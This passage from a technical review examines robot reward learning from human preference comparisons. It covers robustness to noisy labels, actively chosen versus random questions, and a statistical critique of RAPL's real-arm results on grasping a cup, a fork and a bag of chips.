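Screening can also work against a user with an unusual priority. Suppose most answers favour the faster video, and only a few pairs differ in how the arm grips the bag. A network that has learned "faster is better" will give a low probability to the user's correct choice of a slow edge grip over a fast squeeze. RIME could then drop or even reverse that answer, because the network's predictions alone don't show whether an answer is a mistake or reflects a preference the network hasn't learned yet.

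### Scoring by resemblance to a whole set

Like RAPL, Rajaram and colleagues' SARA (Similarity as Reward Alignment) uses labels to shape the encoder and rewards the robot for behavior that resembles preferred examples. The two methods differ in how much weight they give to any single answer.

SARA first breaks up the pairs, putting all the winning clips in a preferred set and all the losing clips in a rejected set. Clips from tied pairs go into both. A network encodes each clip as a vector. SARA then splits each set randomly into two halves, and a second network condenses each half into one vector. Training pulls the two preferred vectors together and pushes them away from the two rejected ones. The halves change in every pass through the data, so the networks can't rely on particular clips. After training, SARA condenses the whole preferred set into one vector $z_p^*$, and the reward at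 time $t$ is the cosine similarity between $z_p^*$ and the encoding of the robot's behaviour so far.

Simple averages show why this can help. Let $m_+$ be the average encoding of the clips that deserved to win and $m_-$ that of the clips that deserved to lose. If a fraction $e$ of answers are reversed at random, the difference between the averages of the two sets becomes

$$[(1-e)m_+ + e\,m_-] - [e\,m_+ + (1-e)m_-] = (1-2e)(m_+ - m_-).$$

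The difference gets shorter but keeps its direction. Besides averaging, SARA's networks can learn to give less weight to clips that don't resemble the rest. But if users systematically mistake the squeeze for the better grip, most clips in the preferred set will show squeezes, and averaging won't remove them.

Breaking up the pairs also loses information. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, B goes into both sets and SARA no longer has a record of where B ranked.

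Rajaram and colleagues reversed some of the human comparisons for six simulated tasks. The table averages the final scores over the tasks. Preference Transformer fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model. The version with dropping ignores the worst-fitting answers, up to 30% of the total. DPPO learns a policy without a reward.

| Method | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
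| Preference Transformer | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |
| Preference Transformer with dropping | 75 | 74 | 71 | 64 |
| DPPO | 70 | 68 | 55 | 52 |

SARA is clearly the steadiest, but a policy can score well on these tasks even when its reward is poor. Policies trained on the true reward averaged only 76. On one hopping task with 40% of answers reversed, SARA's reward had a correlation of 0.02 with the true reward, yet the policy scored 66. This can happen because the policies learn from fixed recordings and stay close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests on other tasks for this reason.

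It is also unclear which part of SARA protects against errors. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the set encoding with encodings of single clips, scores on two of four tasks fell by 12 to 19 points at error rates of 10% and 20%. But the replacement also used a Bradley-Terry reward instead of similarity, so either change could have caused the drop. The gap was smaller at a 40% error rate, where protection should matter most.

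The comparison with SARA points to a weakness in RAPL's scoring, separate from its encoder. RAPL scores the robot against whichever of its ten demonstrations is closest, so if one of them shows a squeeze, a robot that copies it exactly gets a perfect score. One such clip would hardly change a vector that summarises hundreds. But a single summary may blur together several good ways of doing a task, which RAPL keeps separate by using the closest demonstration.

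### Getting more out of each label

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, address the related problem of learning from comparisons how dangerous a robot's behaviour is. The robot must keep its average danger below a limit. Ranking the videos correctly isn't enough for this, because a few disasters can dominate the average. For instance, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others. The Bradley-Terry model tends to underestimate the danger of these rare disasters.

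PbCRL also collects a label for whether each video is safe. Ordinary training pushes the estimated cost $\hat{C}$ of an unsafe video above 0, with a force of $1-\sigma(\hat{C})$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. PbCRL pushes it above a margin $\delta$ instead, with a force of $1-\sigma(\hat{C}-\delta)$. For an unsafe video with an estimated cost of 1, a margin of 1 raises the force from 0.27 to 0.50. The stronger push stretches the upper end of the cost distribution.

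The next table gives the distance between the learned and true distributions of costs in two simulated tasks. A lower distance is better. In one task, a robot steers past obstacles to a target, and in the other, a car avoids a blocked road.

| Labels with errors | Navigation: PbCRL | Navigation: standard | Driving: PbCRL | Driving: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
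| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On navigation, PbCRL lost its large advantage at a 30% error rate. Its distance from the truth had grown almost fivefold, while the standard model's had nearly doubled. The margin may amplify mistakes, because it also applies its stronger push to safe videos wrongly marked unsafe. That would require errors in the safety labels, but the test description mentions errors only in the preference labels. The driving results show no similar drop, but PbCRL had little advantage there to lose. The measurements cover only the learned costs, so we don't know how much less safely the robots would have behaved.

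PbCRL has no separate representation to protect from noisy answers, so its results can't show which of the two designs is better. They do show that a method's lead with clean labels is a poor predictor of its lead with noisy ones. RAPL's lead over direct reward prediction comes from tests with a simulated user who made no mistakes, so it may not hold with noisy labels either.

### Were the human labels really noisy?

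Yang and colleagues also used human comparisons of a simulated hand turning a pen. These comparisons contradicted the simulator's built-in reward in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on the other. The team calls the labels "exceptionally noisy" and says the noise limited their method's performance.

Noise alone does not easily explain the disagreements in the pen data, which contain 100 pairs. Someone who answers at random disagrees with any fixed standard about half the time, and someone who applies that standard correctly more often than not disagrees less. If each of the two percentages comes from 100 clear answers, random answering would produce at least 60 disagreements about 3% of the time and at least 55 about 18% of the time, so it remains a possible explanation, though a slightly unlikely one. But if people had the simulator's standard in mind and erred on 40% of pairs, the chance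 of 60 or more disagreements would be well under one in 10,000.

A rate above 50% makes more sense if people judged the clips by something other than the simulator's summed reward. They may have preferred a hand that was making progress to one that fumbled with a pen already nearly in place, even when the fumbling hand had the higher summed reward. This would be the difference between summed reward and regret that Knox and colleagues described. A shared misperception or a mix-up in how the clips were stored would also explain the rate.

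The robots' results don't settle whether noisy answers should shape the representation, because the policies may have learned mainly from the recordings and hardly at all from the labels. FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89 on the two pen datasets, and DPPO scored 76 and 75, which seems too high for methods that had learned from mostly wrong answers. Yang and colleagues had added an imitation component for the pen task, and Rajaram and colleagues found that different methods scored similarly on this group of hand tasks.

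RIME's one test with people raises the same doubt. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot, knowing only that it should learn to do backflips. They disagreed with an expert's scripted reward in nearly 40% of cases, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of their answers. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, it would carry at most 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 would carry at most about 3 bits, enough to pick one option out of eight. That seems too little to specify a backflip. More likely, the students disagreed with the script mostly on pairs of clips that were similar in quality, or had a different but sensible idea of a backflip.

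Asking several people about the same pairs would show whether answers that contradict the script are random or reflect a shared standard that the script lacks. People who answer at random agree with each other half the time, while people who share a standard agree much more often. A design that filters out answers based on a shared standard as "errors" would remove the information that the encoder needs.

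### The experiment that would decide

All the evidence on noise so far comes from methods that receive the simulator's state instead of camera images.

| Method | What the answers train | Input | Comparisons or rankings | Highest error level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | last layer of the encoder | images | 150 | none added |
| SARA | whole encoder | states and actions | 100–500 | 40% |
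| FB-PbRL | task vector, and optionally the encoder | states | 100–2,000 | about 50% |
| RIME | whole reward network | states and actions | 100–80,000 | 30% |
| PbCRL | whole cost network | states and actions | 20,000 | 30% |

State inputs list the positions of the fingers and the bag as separate numbers, but an image encoder has to extract them. A fixed encoder therefore has more chances to lose information about the grip, and a trained one has more irrelevant detail to associate with wrong answers. Both risks could be larger for a robot with a camera, but we can't tell from these results which would grow more.

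A direct test could use RAPL's simulated grouping task, with its 150 rankings and camera images, to compare three encoders. The first would learn from the rankings alone, as in RAPL. The second would learn from unlabelled videos and then stay fixed, and the rankings would only be used to fit a small reward model. The third would also train on the videos first, then adapt to the rankings while continuing its original training, as in FB-PbRL. The test would corrupt 0% to 40% of the rankings, first evenly across all of them and then only where the ranking depends on whether the robot pushed the objects together.

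Then they would freeze all three encoders and fit new rewards using only correct answers. If the robot then succeeded, the errors had damaged only the old reward, and a user could repair it by answering more questions. If the robot still failed, but the same type of encoder works when trained on clean rankings, the errors had damaged the representation. Repeating the test with demonstrations from the noisy user's top-ranked videos would show how much RAPL depends on having ten good examples.

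## Should the robot choose its questions or take comparisons as they come?

RAPL doesn't choose its questions. In the simulated experiments, Tian and colleagues drew triplets of videos uniformly at random from a fixed collection, regardless of the user's earlier answers, and the simulated user ranked the videos in each.

The collection itself was less random. Tian and colleagues built it so that the true rewards of its videos were spread roughly evenly from low to high. A real robot can't do this because it doesn't know the true reward.

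Suppose a robot has 100 videos of its own attempts to pick up the bag of chips, and it squeezes the middle in 90 of them and holds the edge in 10. In 73% of random triplets, all three videos would show a squeeze, so the user's ranking couldn't show which grip they prefer. Only about 41 of 150 random triplets would include both grips, compared with about 114 if the robot had 50 videos of each. This didn't obviously disadvantage the methods compared with RAPL in the simulations, since direct reward prediction learned from the same triplets. But a real robot that asked at random would probably need more than 150 rankings.

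Both RAPL papers leave the effect of how comparisons are collected to future work. They cite *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), in which the robot chooses what to ask.

### How much would an answer teach?

Active selection starts with a set of candidate rewards that are plausible given the person's answers so far. Sadigh and colleagues pick the pair of videos that should rule out the most candidates, whichever video the person prefers. Later work mostly picks pairs by information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward.

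Suppose there are $M$ candidates, and candidate $m$ gives the first video a probability $p_m$ of winning. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

measures how unpredictable the answer is. It is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy under each candidate:

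$$\text{gain} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

The subtraction removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the robot knew the reward. For example, the robot might ask a person to compare a slow edge grip with a fast squeeze. Half the candidate rewards favor grip over speed and give the edge grip a 0.9 chance of winning, while the other half favor speed and give it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each candidate's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits.

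If two edge grips differ only in whether the arm comes in from the left or the right, every candidate predicts 0.5. The answer is as unpredictable as before, but the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 because either answer fits every candidate equally well.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared information gain with two simpler rules. One picks the pair with the highest entropy, and the other picks the pair on which the candidates disagree most about the winner, measured by the variance of their votes. The example below shows how the three can differ.

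| Candidates' predictions for the first video | Entropy (bits) | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| half 0.51, half 0.49 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| all 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| all 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish among the first three rows, and disagreement doesn't distinguish between the first two because it counts even a very slight preference as a full vote.

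The robot calculates the gain for each pair in a pool, asks about the pair with the highest gain, updates the probabilities of its candidates and repeats. If the user chooses the edge grip in the first example, the total probability of the candidates that put grip first rises from 50% to 90%. Asking the same question again would then yield only 0.21 bits, so the robot usually asks about a different pair.

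The last row of the table shows a weakness of information gain. If every candidate gives the wrong video a 0.9 chance of winning, the gain is still zero and the robot doesn't ask, because information gain measures disagreement among the candidates, and they can all share the same mistake.

### Does choosing beat chance?

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compared the two approaches on 500 simulated users. Each user had a different weighting of the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. The robot trained three small neural networks separately on the same feedback and used them as its candidates.

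When the robot chose its questions by information gain, its final path was closer in quality to the best path than when it asked at random. The difference was statistically significant, but with 500 users even a small difference would be. The result supports choosing questions by information gain, though it doesn't establish how many fewer questions a user would have to answer. The networks also received the robot's state rather than camera images.

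The same experiment included DemPref, an earlier method that also chooses its questions but assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features it already has. With all three features, DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's networks. When the researchers withheld one feature, DemPref got worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted every answer as being about the other two. Well-chosen questions therefore can't make up for a representation that omits something the user cares about, and the answers may even mislead the robot further.

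Zhou and Biyik's tests were broader, covering 12 simulated tasks that included walking, moving through mazes and twirling a pen. For each task, a program answered 60 comparisons after 8 initial ones. Depending on the task, 5–15% of its answers were wrong. The robot could choose from a pool of 150,000 pairs.

Their own method, PreferenceEKF, addresses the difficulty of getting a varied set of candidates when the reward is a neural network with thousands of weights. It first trains the network on the initial answers and records how the weights change. From this record it extracts 200 main directions of change, which form the columns of a matrix $A$. It then restricts the network's weights to

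$$\theta = Az+\theta_*,$$

where $\theta_*$ holds the weights at the end of the initial training and $z$ has only 200 numbers. An extended Kalman filter keeps a best estimate of $z$ and a measure of its uncertainty. After each answer it shifts the estimate in proportion to how surprising the answer was. The robot can then draw as many candidates as it likes from this estimate, and Zhou and Biyik drew 100.

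The experiments compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of producing candidates. An ensemble trains five separate networks. Dropout randomly switches off parts of one network. Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, and last-layer sampling treats only the network's final layer as uncertain. The score below summarises how well each method predicted new answers throughout training.

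| Source of candidates | Score with chosen questions minus score with random ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

These results are for information gain, the only one of the three selection rules that matched or beat random questions for all five methods. This counts dropout as a match, since it did slightly worse with chosen questions but the difference could easily be chance. Choosing questions with either of the two simpler rules did not help PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling.

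How a method learned from the answers mattered more than which questions it asked. When both methods chose their questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from choosing, so with random questions it must still have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. An engineer using an ensemble might do better to replace the learning method before working on how questions are chosen.

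Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the different learned rewards performed about equally well, and close to policies trained on the true reward. However, these policies learned from fixed recordings, which can hide differences between rewards. The tests therefore show that letting the robot choose its questions can improve a reward's predictions, but not that it makes a noticeable difference to the robot's behaviour.

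Zhou and Biyik also tried comparisons made by crowd workers. No method predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a method that learns a single reward can't represent. If one worker puts grip first and the next puts speed first, the second worker's answer undoes what the robot learned from the first worker. A robot that learns from one owner would avoid this problem, but mistakes by the workers could also have contributed to the result.

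### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A robot usually starts with some idea of the reward. For example, a user may first demonstrate how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it well away from the laptop but ignoring how close the arm passes to their own body. The robot may then conclude that the user doesn't mind being close to the arm, or even likes it. This is the confident error from the last row of the first table, and a robot that chooses questions by information gain may ask many before it reaches this error.

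Merker and colleagues correct the robot's belief about the feature weights before it asks any questions. They sort the task's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those the user neglected and those that are irrelevant. The belief is a bell curve with a mean and a precision, where higher precision means more certainty. The method keeps both for well-taught features, sets the precision to zero for neglected features to represent complete uncertainty, and holds the weight near zero for irrelevant features.

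The selection rule stays the same. The candidates now differ mainly on the neglected features, so pairs that differ in these features have the highest gain. Merker and colleagues also tried leaving the faulty belief uncorrected and specifying which features the questions should cover, but correcting the belief worked better.

In two simulated scenes, the robot's choices of path were compared with the best available under the true reward. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief outperformed standard active selection by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one combination, where an arm was carrying a utensil and the user had neglected both the utensil's distance from a person and whether it pointed at them. The baseline robot already chose its questions by information gain, so these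 figures don't measure the advantage of choosing questions over asking them at random.

A study with 12 people tested the corrected belief and a second aid, an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. Each person taught a simulated arm to carry a mug, with and without each aid. They answered ten questions for each of two neglected features. When the robot gave an explanation, it named the neglected feature and asked the person to concentrate on it.

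Both aids significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. When the robot explained its questions, people also found them easier and reported a lower workload, but they didn't clearly prefer those versions. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others.

The simulations suggest that this participant had found a real problem. If people judge only the named feature, the robot can't learn from their answers how to trade it off against everything else. With a single neglected feature, the simulated robot improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, but they haven't tested this.

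The method also depends on a list of named features. In the study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of what the user had neglected, so any errors in the robot's own diagnosis had no effect. A robot that works from 32 unlabelled numbers has no such list, so it couldn't ask the user to watch the grip even if one of the numbers encoded it.

### Informative questions can be hard to answer

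Early in learning, the best questions are often easy ones. Mehta and Losey describe them as pairs for which each candidate makes a confident prediction, but the predictions conflict. Later, the candidates make the same predictions for all the obvious pairs, and only questions about fine distinctions remain.

The user in the earlier example has reward $-(x+3y)$, where $x$ is seconds of delay and $y$ is units of squeezing. Suppose the robot has narrowed its estimate to two candidates, in which one unit of squeezing is as bad as either 2.5 or 3.5 seconds of delay. Among pairs that compare one unit of squeezing with some delay, the most informative uses a delay of 3 seconds. The user would choose the squeeze with 62% probability under the first candidate and 38% under the second, so the robot gains only 0.04 bits from the answer. This user's actual reward is the same for both videos, so the robot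 has selected a question that the user can only answer by guessing. Margin errors would also fall on pairs like this one.

A question can also be hard because the user can't see what they care about. They may have a strong preference about grip, but the bag may hide the fingers. The usual formula ignores this because it assumes that difficulty depends only on the gap in value. If the user can't see the grip half the time and guesses in those cases, the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 from the first example become 0.7 and 0.3, and the gain drops from 0.53 to 0.12 bits. If the user could press a "can't tell" button instead of guessing, the expected gain would be 0.27 bits, more than twice as much as with guessing.

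*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a selection rule around such refusals. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, answers the questions in place of a person and may decline when it can't tell two images apart. On average, five such models declined 76% of the time for frames one to five steps apart in the same video, and only 62% of the answers they gave were correct. For frames more than 30 steps apart, they declined 28% of the time and were almost always right when they answered.

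SPEAR trains a small network on past refusals to predict the probability that the model will answer a question about a pair. It multiplies this probability by the information gain and asks about pairs for which the product is high. Wu and colleagues compared four rules on a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 14.0% |
| Information gain alone | 21.0% |
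| Chance of an answer alone | 69.7% |
| Both multiplied | 80.7% |

Pairs chosen for information gain alone often got no answer. Choosing pairs by the sum of information gain and the chance of an answer raised success by 11 points, but this improvement is uncertain because results varied widely across the five runs behind each figure. To save computing time, the comparison also used a program that imitated the models' refusals, and it declined more often when two images had similar true rewards. A rule that seeks answerable pairs would therefore favour pairs with a large gap in true reward, which may be useful for reasons other than being answerable.

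In a separate test with a real vision-language model, SPEAR needed 960 questions to reach 30% success on the drawer, while a method that asked at random needed 1,640. Excluding refusals, SPEAR used 676 answers and the random method used 729. Nearly all the saving therefore came from asking fewer questions that got no answer, rather than from learning more from each answer.

This rule could backfire when a user cares about something subtle. An edge grip and a middle grip may look much the same from across the room, so the predictor would predict a low chance of an answer and the robot would rarely ask about the pair. SPEAR's tasks, such as opening drawers and closing doors, don't test this, because only success matters in them. For the bag of chips, moving the camera closer would be better than dropping the question.

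### Questions about behaviour the robot won't show

Information gain counts all information about the reward equally, whether or not it affects what the robot will do. Suppose the robot is unsure how much the user minds a knocked-over glass and which grip the user prefers. For a pair of videos about the glass, the candidate rewards put the probability that the user prefers the first video at either 0.9 or 0.1. For a pair about the grip, they put it at either 0.85 or 0.15. The gains are 0.53 and 0.39 bits, so the robot asks about the glass. If its policy never goes near the glass, the answer doesn't change its behavior, and it keeps squeezing the chips because it hasn't learned which grip the user prefers.

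This problem, called query-policy mismatch, matters less when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because an answer about an unusual video still helps estimate weights that apply to every video. But a neural network that takes images as input may learn something about glasses on the floor that doesn't help it evaluate grips.

The obvious remedy is to ask only for comparisons of the robot's current behaviour. SPEAR does roughly this, collecting its pairs while the robot practises. At the start, though, the robot moves at random, and comparing one aimless movement with another teaches it little. SPEAR therefore begins with a rough reward that the vision-language model writes as a program, for example one that rewards moving the gripper closer to the handle. Later, it mixes stretches of random movement into the robot's practice to keep the videos varied.

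Wu and colleagues tested these two additions separately. Without either, the robot's final success rate was about 25%. The rough reward alone raised it to 67%, the random movement alone to 74%, and the two together to 88%. So the supply of videos can matter as much as the rule for choosing among them. RAPL avoided this supply problem by starting with an evenly spread collection.

If the robot asks only about behaviour close to its current behaviour, the reward is not trained on worse behaviour and may score it too highly, as happened with Tien and colleagues' spinning arm. The robot therefore needs to ask some questions about behaviour it should never perform, although performing it for a real user may be unsafe.

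### Choosing questions while the encoder is still learning

All the calculations so far assume that the candidates can express the difference in question, but an encoder that needs alignment may make that impossible. If it gives the edge grip and the middle grip the same 32 numbers, every candidate predicts 0.5, the information gain is zero, and the robot never asks about the grip.

Random selection doesn't have this blind spot. With 50 videos of each grip, about three quarters of random triplets would include both grips, however the encoder represents them. Choosing questions with a misaligned encoder could therefore be worse than asking at random, because the robot would avoid the comparisons that would correct the encoder. The two codes would rarely be identical in practice, but if they are close, the gain is still tiny. Nobody has measured how much harm choosing questions this way does.

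One solution is to treat the encoder as uncertain and keep several versions of it. If half of them encode the grip and predict 0.9, while the other half don't and predict 0.5, the gain is 0.15 bits. That is less than in the earlier example but enough for the robot to ask the question. This works only if at least one version already encodes the grip.

Information gain is also hard to apply to RAPL, because it needs a probability for every possible answer, and RAPL's formula doesn't provide one for rankings of three videos. The formula gives the probability that the second video is closer to the best one than the third is, so it assumes the best video is known. For each choice of best video, the probabilities of the two possible orders of the others add up to 1, so the probabilities of all six rankings add up to 3 instead of 1. A robot could avoid this by showing a video that the user already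 likes and asking only which of two others is better.

The number of weights is another obstacle. RAPL trains about 16,000 of them, and ranking three videos provides at most 2.6 bits of information, so many encoders will fit any realistic set of answers. The robot has to find a small, representative sample of those encoders. Working in a few hundred directions in weight space, as PreferenceEKF does, might help, but those directions come from early training. The robot would still overlook the grip if early training never moved the weights that register it.

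Updating the encoder also changes the distances between videos. With 100 videos there are 4,950 pairs, and RAPL would have to solve an optimal transport problem for every pair under every version of the encoder. With ten versions, the user would have to wait for 49,500 problems to be solved before the next question. The user's earlier answers would still be valid, but the robot would have chosen those questions to reduce uncertainty under the old encoder, which might differ from the uncertainty under the new one.

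Zhou and Biyik avoided most of these problems in their test with images. They trained all of ResNet-18, the same network that RAPL uses, on 150 initial comparisons. They then froze the image encoder and chose further questions only to improve the small reward network on top. Chosen questions did better than random ones overall, but not consistently across the three tasks, and there were only five runs of each. A robot using this method would start choosing its questions only after 150 comparisons, which is as many rankings as RAPL uses in total in simulation.

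No published method appears to align a robot's visual encoder as RAPL does while also actively choosing its questions. SPEAR comes close, because the network that maps images to rewards keeps learning while the robot chooses what to ask. But SPEAR learns a reward directly instead of aligning distances between videos, and its answers come from a model rather than a user. Outside robotics, Jamieson and Nowak worked out in 2011 how to place objects in a low-dimensional space using adaptively selected triplet questions. The RAPL papers take their definition of alignment partly from that work but don't use its adaptive selection.

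A robot can also gather triplets without asking questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people customising a robot browse menus of behaviours, such as head movements and sounds, and try out the ones that interest them. The method learns features from triplets formed from the behaviours they tried and those they ignored. This requires no extra effort from the user, and the information doesn't depend on what the robot's current encoder can express. But ignoring an option is weaker evidence than rejecting it, and someone may try a behaviour out of curiosity and dislike it.

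A robot with a misaligned encoder should probably start with random or freely browsed examples, and choose its questions only once the encoder can tell apart the behaviours that matter. Even then, the robot should keep asking some questions at random, because it has no other way to discover a difference that all its candidates miss.

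## Do results with simulated users carry over to real people?

Tian and colleagues call learning from real end-users "the ultimate test", but a program ranked the videos in all their simulated experiments. They used a program because it can supply any number of rankings, which made it easy to compare 25 triplets with 150. They also wanted to check the learned reward against the true one, which they knew for the program but could not know for a person.

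Simulated users also save time. Zhou and Biyik needed about 98,000 answers, counting every training run, to test a single rule for choosing questions. A person taking three to five seconds per answer would need 80 to 140 hours to give that many. In 2026, Luu and colleagues still described using these scripted teachers as common practice.

### What a simulated user takes for granted

Researchers who simulate a user with a formula assume that the user's wishes fit a formula and that it stays the same from the first question to the last. But the human raters who taught Torne and colleagues' robot to fold shorts changed their criteria as the robot improved.

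The formula is also limited to what the simulator tracks. RAPL's simulated users cared about distances between objects, a goal and an off-limits zone, all of which the simulator computes exactly. Simulating the owner of the bag of chips would require a model of how chips break inside a soft bag.

Even a reward formula that uses the right quantities may describe the task badly. *VLP* (2025) trained simulated robot arms with preference labels from either the simulator's true reward or a model that judges behaviour from images and language. With 100 labels per task, two of the three learning algorithms did about as well with the model's labels as with the true reward's, and sometimes better. The paper suggests that the simulator's rewards for pressing a button, closing a drawer and opening a window may not represent those tasks accurately.

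### RAPL on a real arm

Tian and colleagues also tested RAPL on a real Franka arm, where a person ranked the videos. There were three tasks:

- pick up a cup by its handle, without touching the inside and contaminating the water;
- pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, without touching the tines or dropping it from too high;
- pick up a bag of chips by its edges, without squeezing the middle.

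For each task, they trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing it. A diffusion policy produces a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each policy received images from one camera on the wrist and one overlooking the scene. Using images makes the test harder than the simulated ones, in which the policies received the objects' exact positions.

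The researchers then filmed the policy running from many starting arrangements. The user ranked 20 sets of these videos, and RAPL tuned its encoder on the rankings. The researchers used the resulting reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings of further videos.

Direct preference optimization used the synthetic rankings to adjust the policy. This technique needs neither a simulator nor trial and error. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ the preferred and rejected movements from the same starting image $o$. Training raises

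$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)}}, \qquad \Delta^{\pm} = \log\frac{\pi(a^{\pm}\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{\pm}\mid o)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly a change in the policy counts. Suppose the starting policy takes the edge of the bag with probability 0.4 and squeezes the middle with probability 0.6. Before any training both logarithms are 0, so $P$ is 0.5. If training moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, then with $\alpha = 1$ the value of $P$ rises to 0.78.

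To test a policy, the researchers set up 15 random arrangements of each task. In each, the policy generated 100 possible movements, a program grouped them into four types, and the robot carried out the most likely type. The user graded the result as good or bad. This procedure can exaggerate how much a policy has changed. For example, if 55 of the 100 movements squeeze the object and 45 take hold of its edge, the robot will squeeze it. If ten of the squeezing movements changed to edge movements, the robot would take the edge instead.

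The table gives the share of good grades. The three encoders in the last rows used RAPL's matching formula without learning from preferences.

| Source of the rankings that adjusted the policy | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Manual labels | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
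| Direct reward prediction | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Progress-based encoder | none | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R3M encoder | none | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hidden-patch encoder | none | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

### How much can 15 trials show?

RAPL's 0.8 on the cup task means 12 good grades out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.93. The starting policy got 3 out of 15. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much only about three times in a thousand, so the improvement on the cup is real. But direct reward prediction with 60 rankings scored 0.7, or 10 or 11 out of 15, and two equally good policies would differ from each other by at least as much as RAPL and this method did more than half the time.

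The results on the other two tasks are less clear. On the fork task, RAPL scored 0.5 and the starting policy scored 0.2, but chance alone would produce a gap this large 13–25% of the time. (The range comes from rounding, since 0.5 could be 7 or 8 out of 15.) Manual labels scored 0.7, and RAPL's shortfall against them could also be due to chance. On the chips task, the score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, a gap that chance alone would produce 14–27% of the time.

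Pooling the three tasks gives 45 trials per method, which makes the comparison more reliable. RAPL and manual labels both average 0.67, while the starting policy and direct prediction with 20 rankings both average 0.27. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. With 60 rankings, direct prediction averages 0.50, and the evidence that RAPL does better is suggestive at best. Even so, matching direct prediction with a third of the rankings would be useful.

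In simulation, every encoder that hadn't learned from preferences nearly always failed, but on the chips task the progress-based encoder scored 0.6, the same as manual labels. It did badly with the fork, so the chips result may be luck, or the encoder may happen to capture something about how the gripper meets the bag.

These calculations account only for chance variation in how the objects were arranged. The results also depend on which 20 rankings the user gave and whether any were wrong. Tian and colleagues repeated their training five times in the toy simulations but report no repeats on the real arm, so a second set of 20 rankings could make the robot behave noticeably differently.

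### What "5x less" compares

Tian and colleagues conclude that RAPL needs five times less human preference data, based on a comparison of RAPL's 20 rankings with the 100 that the researchers labelled by hand. They chose both numbers in advance. To measure the saving, they would have had to reduce the number of manual labels until the score dropped below RAPL's. If 50 manual labels had worked as well as 100, RAPL would have needed two and a half times less data, not five.

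Direct preference optimization received 200 synthetic rankings from RAPL but only 100 manual ones. This difference is fair, since RAPL is meant to produce extra rankings, but it means that the manual labels are not an upper limit on performance. The conclusion also reports five times less data "than prior methods", although the prior method in the table, direct reward prediction, never had more than 60 rankings.

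RAPL may reduce the time needed to collect feedback by less than it reduces the number of rankings. Collecting 200 rankings took a day, or 2.4 minutes per ranking if the day lasted eight hours. Most of that time probably went on running the robot and resetting the scene, not on ranking the videos. RAPL still needs those videos to be recorded, so it saves the user's effort more than the robot's time.

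### Who was the user?

Tian and colleagues refer throughout to "the end-user" and don't report how many people took part, who they were, or whether any were members of the team. The results could come from a single person. The end-user both ranked the training videos and graded the final behaviour, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which method produced each robot movement. A grader who knows which policy is new may score its borderline grips more generously.

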